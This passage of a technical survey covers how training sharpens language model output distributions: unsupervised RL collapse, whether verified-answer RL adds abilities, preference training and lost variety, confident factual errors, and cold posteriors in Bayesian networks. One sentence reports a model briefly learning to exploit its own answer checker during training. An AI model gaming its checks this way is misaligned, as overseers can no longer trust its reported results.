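where π is the model in training, |y| is the number of tokens and λ is a value learned for each prompt. The loss is zero when π(y) = p(y)^α × exp(−λ|y|). For α above one, the values p(y)^α add up to less than one, so λ has to be negative, and every extra token earns a small bonus. The bonus offsets the power distribution's bias toward short texts. Among texts of the same length, the ranking is the same as under the power distribution.

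The team trained on 18,000 mathematics problems without using the answers, with α = 4 for base models and α = 2 for tuned ones. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and GPQA, in percent. GRPO used the correct answers.

| Model | Plain sampling | Low temperature | PowerFlow | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.9 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.9 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 32.8 |
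| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (tuned) | 17.1 | 21.9 | 22.9 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.0 | 35.9 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

Sharpening does not account for all of PowerFlow's improvement. The method also penalizes solutions without a clearly marked final answer, and the graders check for that mark. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Chen and colleagues ran a control that kept the penalty but set α = 1, which removes the sharpening. It scored 29.9%, about two thirds of the way from plain sampling to the full method.

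For creative writing, they flattened tuned models with α = 0.5, reasoning that earlier training on human preferences had sharpened the models too much. They compared 30 responses to each of 200 prompts for poems, stories and jokes. The flattened models' responses were more varied and rated higher in quality than the original tuned models' responses, whereas raising the temperature increased variety but lowered quality. Another language model gave the ratings, so human readers may not agree.

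### Accuracy that rises and then falls

PowerFlow always measures likelihood under the original model. Many other methods reward a model according to its current confidence, so the reward changes as the model trains. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five of these rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They trained the base model Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems from AIME and AMC.

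| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The same final answer as most other samples | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole text | Very short answers |
| Log-probability per token | A high average over the text | Repetition |
| Token entropy | Low uncertainty about each next token | Repetition |

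With the majority-vote reward, the model at first did as well as or better than one trained on the correct answers. Later, its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. varied the training temperature, batch size, penalty strength and number of samples for all five rewards, and performance eventually got worse in nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

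The short and repetitive answers have the same causes described earlier for PowerFlow. The majority vote needs a separate explanation because its reward does not depend on length or wording. With a penalty of strength β, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by up to exp(1/β). If that answer starts with a 40% share and β = 1, three rounds at this maximum raise its share to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. He et al. prove that the model ends up always giving the majority answer if the majority never changes.

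This result alone does not explain why accuracy collapses. A model that always gave its initial majority answers would be as accurate as majority voting, which is usually more accurate than a single sample. The proof's assumption must therefore fail in long training runs. All questions share the same parameters, so reinforcing a wrong answer to one question can change the answers to others. If a wrong answer becomes the majority for another question, training then reinforces that answer too. The measurements fit this explanation, since the majority answers became less accurate before the collapse.

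### When confidence matched correctness

To separate these effects, He and colleagues trained the model on each of 25 MATH500 problems individually, with average log-probability per token as the reward. Each run lasted 100 rounds, with eight samples per round. On 22 problems, the correctness of the greedy-decoded answer did not change, and the model only became more confident. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

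The outcome depended on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. It was usually correct in the two problems that improved, even though the greedy answer started out wrong. In the problem that got worse, the highest-reward sample alternated between right and wrong. This is close to a direct test of the covariance rule within individual questions, although it uses only the top sample instead of the full gap δ.

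Training on one problem could also help with another. The team trained separately on six problems where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, and greedy decoding still went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training set. Both had also improved when the model was trained on each alone, so their likelier answers were already mostly correct. Sharpening can therefore spread between questions, which would do harm on questions where confident answers are wrong.

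Stability also depended on the number of training problems. Training remained stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Accuracy on other tests rose even when the team chose 32 problems whose initial majority answers were nearly all wrong. The model's output distribution moved only about half as far with 32 problems as with 512, which suggests that the model adjusted to those few problems without changing much elsewhere. Training on the 40 problems of the AMC test itself, without their answers, also improved accuracy without collapse.

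Some models trained much longer than others before collapsing. The majority-vote reward of a base Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was almost entirely wrong by step 200. For a related model already trained on another model's reasoning, the reward stayed more than 80% accurate throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to test which models are worth training, since the test needs no answer key and used about a sixth of the tokens.

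### Removing the wrong targets

If wrong majority answers cause the collapse, removing them should prevent it. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three Qwen3 models, comparing training on correct answers, on majority answers, and on majority answers from only the questions where the majority was right. The models trained on all majority answers improved briefly and then deteriorated quickly, but training remained stable when the wrong majority answers were removed.

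Discarding them requires an answer key, so this tests the cause but isn't a practical remedy. The evidence is still strong because the stable runs also rewarded the model for agreeing with itself, which does no damage while the majority answer is right.

Wang and colleagues then asked which mistakes are most worth correcting when labels are expensive. Correcting the questions where the right answer would change the training signal most worked, but randomly chosen corrections did not prevent collapse. GRPO standardizes the rewards within each group of samples, so this change is easy to calculate. If six of eight samples share a wrong answer and the other two are correct, the distance between the standardized rewards before and after correction is 5.7. If the other two are also wrong, the distance is only 2.8, because a group without a correct sample gives no signal once the label is fixed.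 Labels are therefore most useful for questions where the right answer appears among the samples but is not the most common answer. A small classifier can estimate which questions these are. With labels for 20% of the questions, the resulting method consistently beat training on majority answers alone.

He and colleagues tried having the model check its own work as another source of correction. They used number puzzles, where finding a solution is hard but checking one takes a line of arithmetic. The model briefly learned to exploit its checker, then recovered and continued to improve. An instruction-tuned model did this reliably, while the base model's success depended heavily on the wording of the checking prompt.

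### Does training on correct answers only sharpen?

Reinforcement learning with verified answers is the standard way to train reasoning models. A program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Researchers disagree about whether such training teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more consistent on problems they could already solve. Many call the second possibility sharpening, but it differs from raising probabilities to a power.

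With a reward of 1 for correct answers and the same kind of penalty as before, the ideal trained distribution is proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β). This multiplies the probability of every correct solution, rare or common, by the same factor. Mistakes become less probable, including common ones that the power distribution could amplify. Ideal training would also raise pass@k at every k, as long as the original model had some chance of success.

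In practice, training on verified answers often does not teach a model new solutions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with versions trained this way. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. The trained models' solutions also had high likelihood under the base models, which suggests that the base models could already have written them.

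Lucky guesses can inflate such results. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time, and a model that gives more varied answers is more likely to hit the right one by chance. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 grade-school problems that the base model answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

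Formal proofs avoid the problem because a proof checker rejects guesses. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO on 9,600 statements. The trained model did better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with large numbers of attempts, up to 512. The paper traced this to a rank bias, in which GRPO tended to raise the probability of correct proofs that were already likely and almost never raised the probability of the least likely ones.

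In repeated sampling, the rarest successes matter most when k, the number of attempts, is large. Suppose training makes every correct proof 20% more probable. For a theorem with a success rate of 1 in 512, the chance of a correct proof in one attempt barely rises, but the chance of at least one in 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%.

The training objective does not require this bias, and He, Fried and Welleck reversed it by reducing the reward for correct proofs that the model already found likely, by up to a quarter. With this change and an extra pass over each batch, the model solved 8,065 training theorems, compared with 7,860 under ordinary GRPO and 7,707 before training. Pass@k improved at large k but fell slightly at one and two attempts. *CoRPO* (2025) describes another experiment that supports the same conclusion, in which penalizing only wrong answers improved pass@k at every k,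 while rewarding only correct ones reduced variety.

### Evidence that training adds abilities

GRPO is also limited on the hardest problems. If every sample fails, all rewards and their differences from the average are zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of 1%, this happens in 72% of groups of 32 samples.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first drew 256 samples per problem to find the problems a model could solve barely or not at all. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a stronger teacher model's solutions to 20 of these problems, then ran ordinary GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points from the starting models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. The models could solve more problems after training, but some of the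 new reasoning came from the teacher. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model extends what a model can solve.

Longer training may achieve this without a teacher. Tomihari and Sato cite work by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which models trained with prolonged reinforcement learning outperformed base models even when allowed many attempts per problem. If that result holds generally, the flat or falling curves in other studies come from the particular training runs rather than from a limit of the method.

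In the most detailed recent comparison, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models with GRPO and measured how much of the gain they could reproduce without training. On MATH500, Karan and Du's sampler at α = 4 recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain. On the harder AIME problems, it did no better than greedy decoding for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and worse for the 8-billion-parameter one. Part of the shortfall is a failure of the sampler, which left 22% of responses without a final answer, compared with 12% for ordinary sampling, and produced more responses that ended in repetition.

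Zhang and colleagues got much better results by inserting the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's, and sampling from the base model everywhere else. This replaced only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain on AIME. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules lowered accuracy substantially.

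This is hard to explain as token-level sharpening. At every replaced position, the inserted token was by definition not the base model's most likely one, so a lower temperature would have made it even less likely relative to the top token. Starting with "Alright" and using the base model's most likely token at such positions gave 14.7% accuracy on AIME, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's tokens. Training had therefore changed which token was most likely at a few positions.

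The same replacements also preserved more variety. The table shows pass@k on 120 AIME problems, in percent.

| Model | Method | One attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| | Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| | Base model with replaced tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Base model | 19.8 | 38.6 | 68.3 |
| | Trained model | 28.3 | 50.1 | 66.8 |
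| | Base model with replaced tokens | 27.2 | 51.7 | 72.5 |

Like the models Yue and colleagues studied, the trained models clearly outperform the base model at one attempt but lose that lead by 256 attempts. The mixed method kept nearly all of the lead at one attempt and outperformed the trained model at 256, so higher accuracy does not require a loss of variety. It is less certain that the mixed method solves problems the base model cannot. For the 4-billion-parameter model, its lead over the base model at 256 attempts was 5.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 10.7.

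## Preference training and the loss of variety

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model in two stages. They first train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then they have people compare pairs of answers and train the model to write the kind that people prefer. The second stage isn't meant to sharpen the model, but chat models often give much less varied answers than their base models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this happens because people prefer familiar text, and training on this preference raises the base model's distribution to a power above one, which sharpens it.

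### How a taste for the familiar becomes an exponent

Training needs a numerical reward r(y) for each answer. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁))),

so an answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. With the usual penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model p, the ideal result is again proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, has the same ideal result but learns from the pairs without a separate reward model.

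Zhang and colleagues divide the reward into the answer's true usefulness u(y) and a bonus for familiarity:

r(y) = u(y) + w log p(y).

The base model learned from vast amounts of human text, so its log-likelihood serves as a measure of how familiar an answer sounds. Since exp(w log p(y) / β) equals p(y)^(w/β), the ideal trained model is

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + w/β) × exp(u(y)/β).

The exponent is therefore α = 1 + w/β. Rewarding a model only with its own log-likelihood, as in self-training, is the special case where w = 1 and u is constant. A more accurate reward model would not remove the exponent, because it would more closely reproduce the raters' preference for familiar text.

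### Measuring the preference

To test whether w is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt and checked whether the answer with the higher log-likelihood per token got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated w at 0.57 with likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with likelihoods from GLM-4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. An answer whose log-likelihood per token was one standard deviation higher than the other's would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

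Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more probable, so w may partly reflect real quality. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. That comparison did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the datasets.

It is also unclear how large an exponent these numbers imply. With β = 0.1, a weight of 0.57 on the log-likelihood of the whole answer would give α = 6.7. But the estimate applies to the average log-likelihood per token, so the weight must be divided by the answer's length. For a 200-token answer, the exponent would be only 1.03. The data show that raters favor familiar text, but not that this preference alone is enough to cause collapse.

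### Why equally good answers suffer most

Suppose w = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which gives α = 3, and the base model tells a stock joke three times as often as a fresher one. If the two jokes are equally good, the trained model tells the stock joke 27 times as often as the fresher one. If the fresher joke is more useful by 0.5, that ratio falls to 3.7. If it is more useful by 1, the trained model tells the fresher joke twice as often as the stock joke.

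Familiarity therefore matters little when one answer is clearly better, as with a sum or a date, but it decides the outcome when many answers are equally good. Without the familiarity bonus, the more likely of two equally good jokes would stay three times as likely as the other. The bonus widens that gap, which removes variety without improving quality, as sharpening did with the two equally good outputs in the earlier example.

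Creative writing has many such ties. Zhang and colleagues show three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves one side of the bed cold. When they asked models to name a US state, the models mostly named a few, such as California and Texas.

### Other causes of collapse

Most of the loss of variety can occur before preference training begins. Zhang and colleagues followed the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model through its training and measured the variety of its poems on a scale where 100% means the poems have no similarity in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%, the model after supervised fine-tuning 20.8%, and the model after DPO 10.8%. About 70% of the loss therefore came from imitating example answers, which involves no comparisons between answers. DPO then roughly halved the remaining variety. The familiarity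 account predicts this drop, but other mechanisms could also cause it.

Some model families lost the most variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO, according to work by Karouzos and colleagues (2026) cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026).

Supervised fine-tuning can also restore variety if the examples are varied and numerous. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three opinion surveys. They measured how often two independent answers from a model to the same question matched, and compared this with the rate for two people from the same demographic group. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four came within 10% of the human rate on every survey. The fourth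 model had started near the human rate, and small datasets moved it away before larger ones brought it back. The experiment shows that fine-tuning does not have to reduce a model's variety, although choosing among listed survey answers is much simpler than writing a poem.

The penalty used in training may also reduce variety. A weak penalty magnifies every difference in reward, whatever its source. At β = 0.02, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two answers by e⁵, or about 150, even if w is zero. Skobelev and colleagues cite a proof by GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) that the optimal distribution is concentrated for common combinations of rewards and penalties, so the penalty cannot guarantee variety.

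The two explanations predict different favorites. If familiarity causes the collapse, the trained model should settle on answers that were already most likely under the base model. If small reward differences cause it, the favorite could be any answer that receives a slightly higher reward. California and Texas fit the first explanation. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder case, in which GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. Valparaíso is probably not the most familiar city in web text, although it may be a more typical reply to a request for a random one. A better test would compare the favorites of many tuned models with the rankings of their own base models.

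The chat format also reduces variety. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) found that the markers separating the user's turn from the model's make answers to open-ended prompts more alike, even at high sampling temperature.

### When different models give the same answer

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that a model gives similar answers when it responds repeatedly to the same open-ended prompt, and that models from different developers also give similar answers to one another. Skobelev and colleagues cite a benchmark in which 15 models all understated the variation in people's survey answers. They also cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which AI help improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another.

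Sharpening could produce agreement between models that never learned from each other. Suppose two base models share the distribution from the earlier example because they learned from similar text, with one answer at probability 0.2 and 80 others at 0.01 each. They give the same answer 5% of the time. If preference training squares the probabilities of both, they agree 69% of the time. Developers who use similar preference data, or train on another company's outputs, would get a similar result for a different reason, so agreement across models is weak evidence for the hidden exponent.

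### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. They ask the model for five answers and a probability for each, reasoning that even a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. By this reasoning, "tell me a joke" gets one stock joke, but a request for a distribution of jokes gets a varied set, because that is the most typical response to such a request.

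The table gives average variety scores from *Verbalized Sampling*, on the same scale as before, and people's ratings of how different two outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Measure | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Variety score | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| | Human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | Variety score | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
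| | Human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | Variety score | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| | Human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list gives nearly all of the gain for jokes. For poems and stories, human raters saw little benefit from a list alone and more from adding probabilities.

The simple version of the prompt lowered the quality of the writing, as graded by another language model. Scores, typically in the 60s, fell by 4.3 points for two smaller models and 2.7 points for two larger ones. A version that requests the answers over several turns avoided the loss and raised the larger models' scores by 5.0 points. Variety was also useful in training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained small models on 1,000 synthetic mathematics problems, problems written one per request lowered average accuracy from 32.8% to 30.6%, while problems written with verbalized sampling raised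 it to 36.1%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method recovers the distribution learned in pretraining. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for US states were close to the states' frequencies in a large web dataset, with a KL divergence of 0.12. The model can therefore describe the distribution, but it could know which states people mention most without having kept its original sampling probabilities.

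### Confident errors on factual questions

On factual questions, losing variety can remove signs of a model's uncertainty. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models and their tuned versions on 22,267 such questions, using greedy decoding. It defined confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The last column gives the share of answers at or above that threshold that were wrong.

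| Model | Version | Accuracy | Confident errors | Share of confident answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Base | 52.3% | 97 | 3.9% |
| | Tuned | 41.6% | 1,366 | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 45.9% | 50 | 2.6% |
| | Tuned | 37.9% | 1,768 | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 55.3% | 38 | 2.6% |
| | Tuned | 45.6% | 596 | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Base | 57.7% | 56 | 3.2% |
| | Tuned | 47.6% | 560 | 10.5% |
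| Qwen3-14B | Base | 51.0% | 104 | 3.7% |
| | Tuned | 43.4% | 2,061 | 23.5% |

Repeated sampling exposes few of these errors. For 68.4% of them, the tuned models gave the same wrong answer in all ten samples at a temperature of 0.7. A common detector based on disagreement between samples ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 78% of the time for base models, but only 51% of the time for tuned models, barely above chance.

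Sharpening could account for part of the increase, since an exponent of 4 raises a confidence of 0.70 to 0.97 when there are only two possible answers. But token-level sharpening doesn't change greedy answers or their accuracy. Accuracy fell by 7.6 to 10.7 points, so tuning must also have changed which answers the models preferred. To isolate the effect of sharpening, one would lower the base model's temperature until its average confidence matched the tuned model's, then count its confident errors. The study's main comparisons don't include this control.

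To test the effect of the chat format, Huang and colleagues gave three tuned models the same plain prompts as their base versions. The tuned models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the models' parameters explain most of the increase, but their counts support this only for Mistral-7B, where just over half of the increase (51%) remained without the chat format, compared with 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama-3-8B.

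They also examined DPO separately. Its loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, so training keeps pushing the gap wider. One pass of DPO on an already tuned Mistral-7B raised the number of confident errors only slightly, from 1,615 to 1,630. After eight passes there were 2,409, and accuracy had dropped from 47.6% to 43.8%. When they capped the gap, with a lower cap where the original model was less certain, eight passes gave 1,559 confident errors and no loss of accuracy. Excessive preference training can therefore cause confident errors, but most of this model's errors were there before the experiment began.

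### Whether a higher temperature restores variety

If preference training only sharpened the base model, a higher temperature would undo it, because raising p(y)^α to the power 1/α gives back p(y). With the usefulness term included, the result is p(y) × exp(u(y)/(αβ)), which has the base model's variety and still favors better answers. This prediction is for temperature applied to whole texts, but ordinary software applies it to each token.

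Tests of raising the ordinary sampling temperature have been discouraging. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026), raising the temperature of a tuned 3-billion-parameter model to 1.5 restored some variety but lowered quality by 0.81 points. Voting over the more varied answers recovered only 0.17 points, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that OLMo, an open language model, needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training data, and that the resulting text fit the data less well.

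Some distributions are too concentrated for any practical temperature setting to restore variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), tuned models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the gap in log-probability exceeded 14, or odds of more than a million to one. A temperature of 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

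Even sharpening's exact inverse has limits once training has changed the order of the answers. Skobelev and colleagues start from the fact that temperature applied to whole outputs keeps their ranking, and work out how much variety it can reach. They measure variety by the effective number of outputs, which is one divided by the probability that two independent samples match. As the temperature rises, this number moves from the number of tied modes, usually one, toward the number of outputs with nonzero probability. No temperature takes it outside that range. A suitable temperature can give a model the right amount of variety and still leave the wrong outputs on top, as in their example with six outputs:

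| Output | Model | Model at T = 1.5 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Effective number | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The sixth output should be as common as the first, but it remains the rarest at every temperature above zero. Language models give nearly every string of tokens some probability, so the upper limit on variety hardly matters for them. The difficulty is that most of those strings are nonsense.

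### Why sampling rules recover so little

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes variety from coverage, the share of acceptable human text that a model can plausibly produce. As temperature increases, coverage often rises a little, peaks and then falls below its starting value. It falls because a higher temperature gives more weight to unsuitable tokens in the unreliable tail of the distribution.

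Suppose 100 acceptable tokens equally share 99.9% of the probability at each step, and 49,900 unacceptable ones equally share the rest. At a temperature of 1, a 200-token text has an 82% chance of containing no unacceptable token. The chance falls to 17% at a temperature of 1.2 and to less than one in a million at 1.5. Verine and colleagues therefore recommend changing the training loss so that the model covers more of the acceptable text, then lowering the temperature when quality matters more than variety.

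Cutting off unlikely tokens, as nucleus sampling does, can't fully solve the problem if some invalid tokens rank above valid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested for this by forcing a model to continue with each of many candidate tokens, letting it finish the text by greedy decoding, and having another model judge whether the result was valid. They found valid and invalid tokens mixed far down the ranking. Even the best cutoff at each step either dropped valid tokens or admitted invalid ones, and the tradeoff got worse over the three steps they examined. Larger models did only slightly better.

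Small losses at each step compound over a text. If a safe cutoff discards 10% of the valid continuations at each of 50 points, only 0.5% of the valid texts can still be generated. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that every rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens suffers this kind of exponential loss, however it chooses the cutoff.

This result does not apply to verbalized sampling, because a different prompt gives the model a different distribution, in which other answers can rank first. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their prompt gave a better balance of variety and quality than asking for one poem at a time. Raising the temperature as well improved the balance further.

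## Bayesian neural networks that predict better with a sharpened posterior

So far, the exponent has acted on a model's outputs. It can also act on the posterior, the distribution over a network's parameters given the training data. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) showed that neural networks can predict much better when the posterior is sharper than Bayes' rule prescribes, which they called the cold posterior effect.

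The effect is puzzling because Bayes' rule should give the best predictions on average if the prior, the likelihood and the computation are all correct. If sharpening helps, at least one of them must be wrong. Researchers have found evidence against each, and the effect probably has several causes.

### Why Bayes' rule should be best

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. If the true setting comes from the prior and the model with that setting generates the data, the averaged prediction equals the actual frequency of each outcome among all cases with the same data. In the earlier coin example, eight heads in ten tosses gave a prediction of 0.75. If the coin's chance of heads came from the uniform prior, the next toss after such a run is heads 75% of the time. A forecast's average log-likelihood is highest only when the forecast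 matches the true frequency. An exponent of 5 gives a forecast of 0.79, which lowers the average log-likelihood by about 0.004 per toss.

Sharpening can help when the prior is wrong. Suppose 21 parameter settings of an image classifier have equal prior probability. One gives the recorded label of every training image a probability of 0.99, and the other 20 give it 0.90. After ten images, the confident setting is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as probable as each of the others, but together the others still hold 89% of the posterior. The averaged prediction therefore gives the label of a similar new image a probability of 0.91. Raising the posterior to the power 5 increases the ratio to 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117, so the confident setting holds 85% of the posterior and the averaged probability rises to 0.98.

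The better forecast is 0.91 if the prior was right, but 0.98 if the labels are almost never wrong. The same arithmetic made a single blank translation outweigh thousands of good ones. Here, though, the many improbable items are mediocre parameter settings, so giving them less weight improves the prediction.

### Two networks that did better when cooled

Wenzel and colleagues first tested ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They drew 27 networks from the posterior and averaged their predictions. At T = 1, where the posterior follows Bayes' rule, the average did worse than a single network with ordinary training, which reached 92.2% accuracy. Accuracy and log-likelihood both improved markedly at temperatures below 1/10. Even at T = 0.0001, the average beat both the T = 1 average and the single network.

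The second test used a smaller network that classified film reviews from the website IMDB as positive or negative. It did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Such temperatures treat the dataset as larger than it is. At T = 1/5, the exponent is 5, so the posterior is computed as if the dataset contained five copies of every example, just as the ten coin tosses earlier counted as fifty. At T = 0.0001, each image counts ten thousand times. Unlike real repetitions, these copies add no new evidence, so the posterior becomes more certain than the data justify.

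Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier sampling studies that also cooled their posteriors. In two of them, the cooling began as a programming error. A third used T = 1/5 to roughly account for training on altered copies of the images. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

*A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* (Aitchison, 2020) calls a posterior cold if the exponent applies to both the likelihood and the prior, and tempered if it applies only to the likelihood. Samplers usually target cold posteriors, while variational methods, which fit a simpler distribution to the posterior, usually target tempered ones. Changing the width of the usual Gaussian prior turns one into the other, so most of the explanations below apply to both.

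### Was the sampling accurate?

The posterior of a neural network is too complicated to calculate, so Wenzel and colleagues sampled it with a method from physics. The parameters move like a particle over a landscape whose low points are parameter values that fit the data and the prior well. Friction slows the particle, and random kicks keep it moving. The strength of the kicks depends on T, so errors in the simulation could act like stronger kicks and make a lower T look better than it is.

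They checked this in several ways. Statistics computed from the particle's motion matched the intended temperature. On very small networks, the method agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower sampler that corrects its own errors. They generated the data for that comparison from the prior, so T = 1 had to be best, and it was with both samplers. The gradients were noisy because they came from small random batches of data, but temperatures below 1 remained best for every batch size from 32 to 256. They concluded from an analysis of larger ensembles that drawing more networks would not have removed the disadvantage of T = 1.

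These checks make a gross sampling error unlikely, but the comparison with the slower sampler covered only networks with ten units per layer. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on full-size networks, using 512 specialized chips. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data. Separate runs gave nearly the same predictions for most test examples, although they did not explore all the same parameter settings.

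Their results contradicted the earlier ones. At T = 1, the Bayesian average was more accurate than either a single network or an ensemble of separately trained networks on both CIFAR-10 and IMDB. On IMDB, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the temperatures they tried.

### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images. They had left it out of their own experiments, and when they also turned it off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect on CIFAR-10 disappeared.

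Data augmentation can't explain the IMDB result, because Wenzel and colleagues used none on text. The two IMDB experiments used different samplers and different prior variances, 1 in the first and 1/40 in the second. Either difference might explain why one study needed cooling and the other did not.

Augmentation is a problem because the usual procedure does not define a proper likelihood. It replaces each image with a random variant at every step, which amounts to averaging the log-probability of the label over variants. Suppose a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one variant of an image, and 0.1 and 0.9 for another. Averaging the logarithms and exponentiating gives each class √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. These sum to 0.6 instead of 1, so they are not a probability distribution.

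*Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) rejects the argument that augmentation justifies a lower temperature by supplying more data. A person labeled the original image once, and the procedure copied that label to every variant, so the variants' labels are not independent observations. An image also has infinitely many possible small rotations, and counting each as a new example would make the prior irrelevant.

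They instead built augmentation into the model. One version averages the network's predicted probabilities over all variants of an image, and another averages the raw scores before turning them into probabilities. Both versions give probabilities that add up to 1. Restricting each image to eight fixed variants let them calculate the likelihood exactly.

The cold posterior effect persisted in three of the four combinations tested. The exception was averaging raw scores over the fixed variants, which predicted much worse than the others. Averaging probabilities over unrestricted variants at T = 0.001 gave the best result. So an improper likelihood can't be the whole explanation.

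Like Izmailov and colleagues, they found almost no effect without augmentation, but they drew the opposite conclusion. Augmentation makes networks more accurate, so a model that includes it is probably closer to the truth. The theory predicts good results at T = 1 only for the right model. They think the model without augmentation happens to be wrong in a way that hides the effect.

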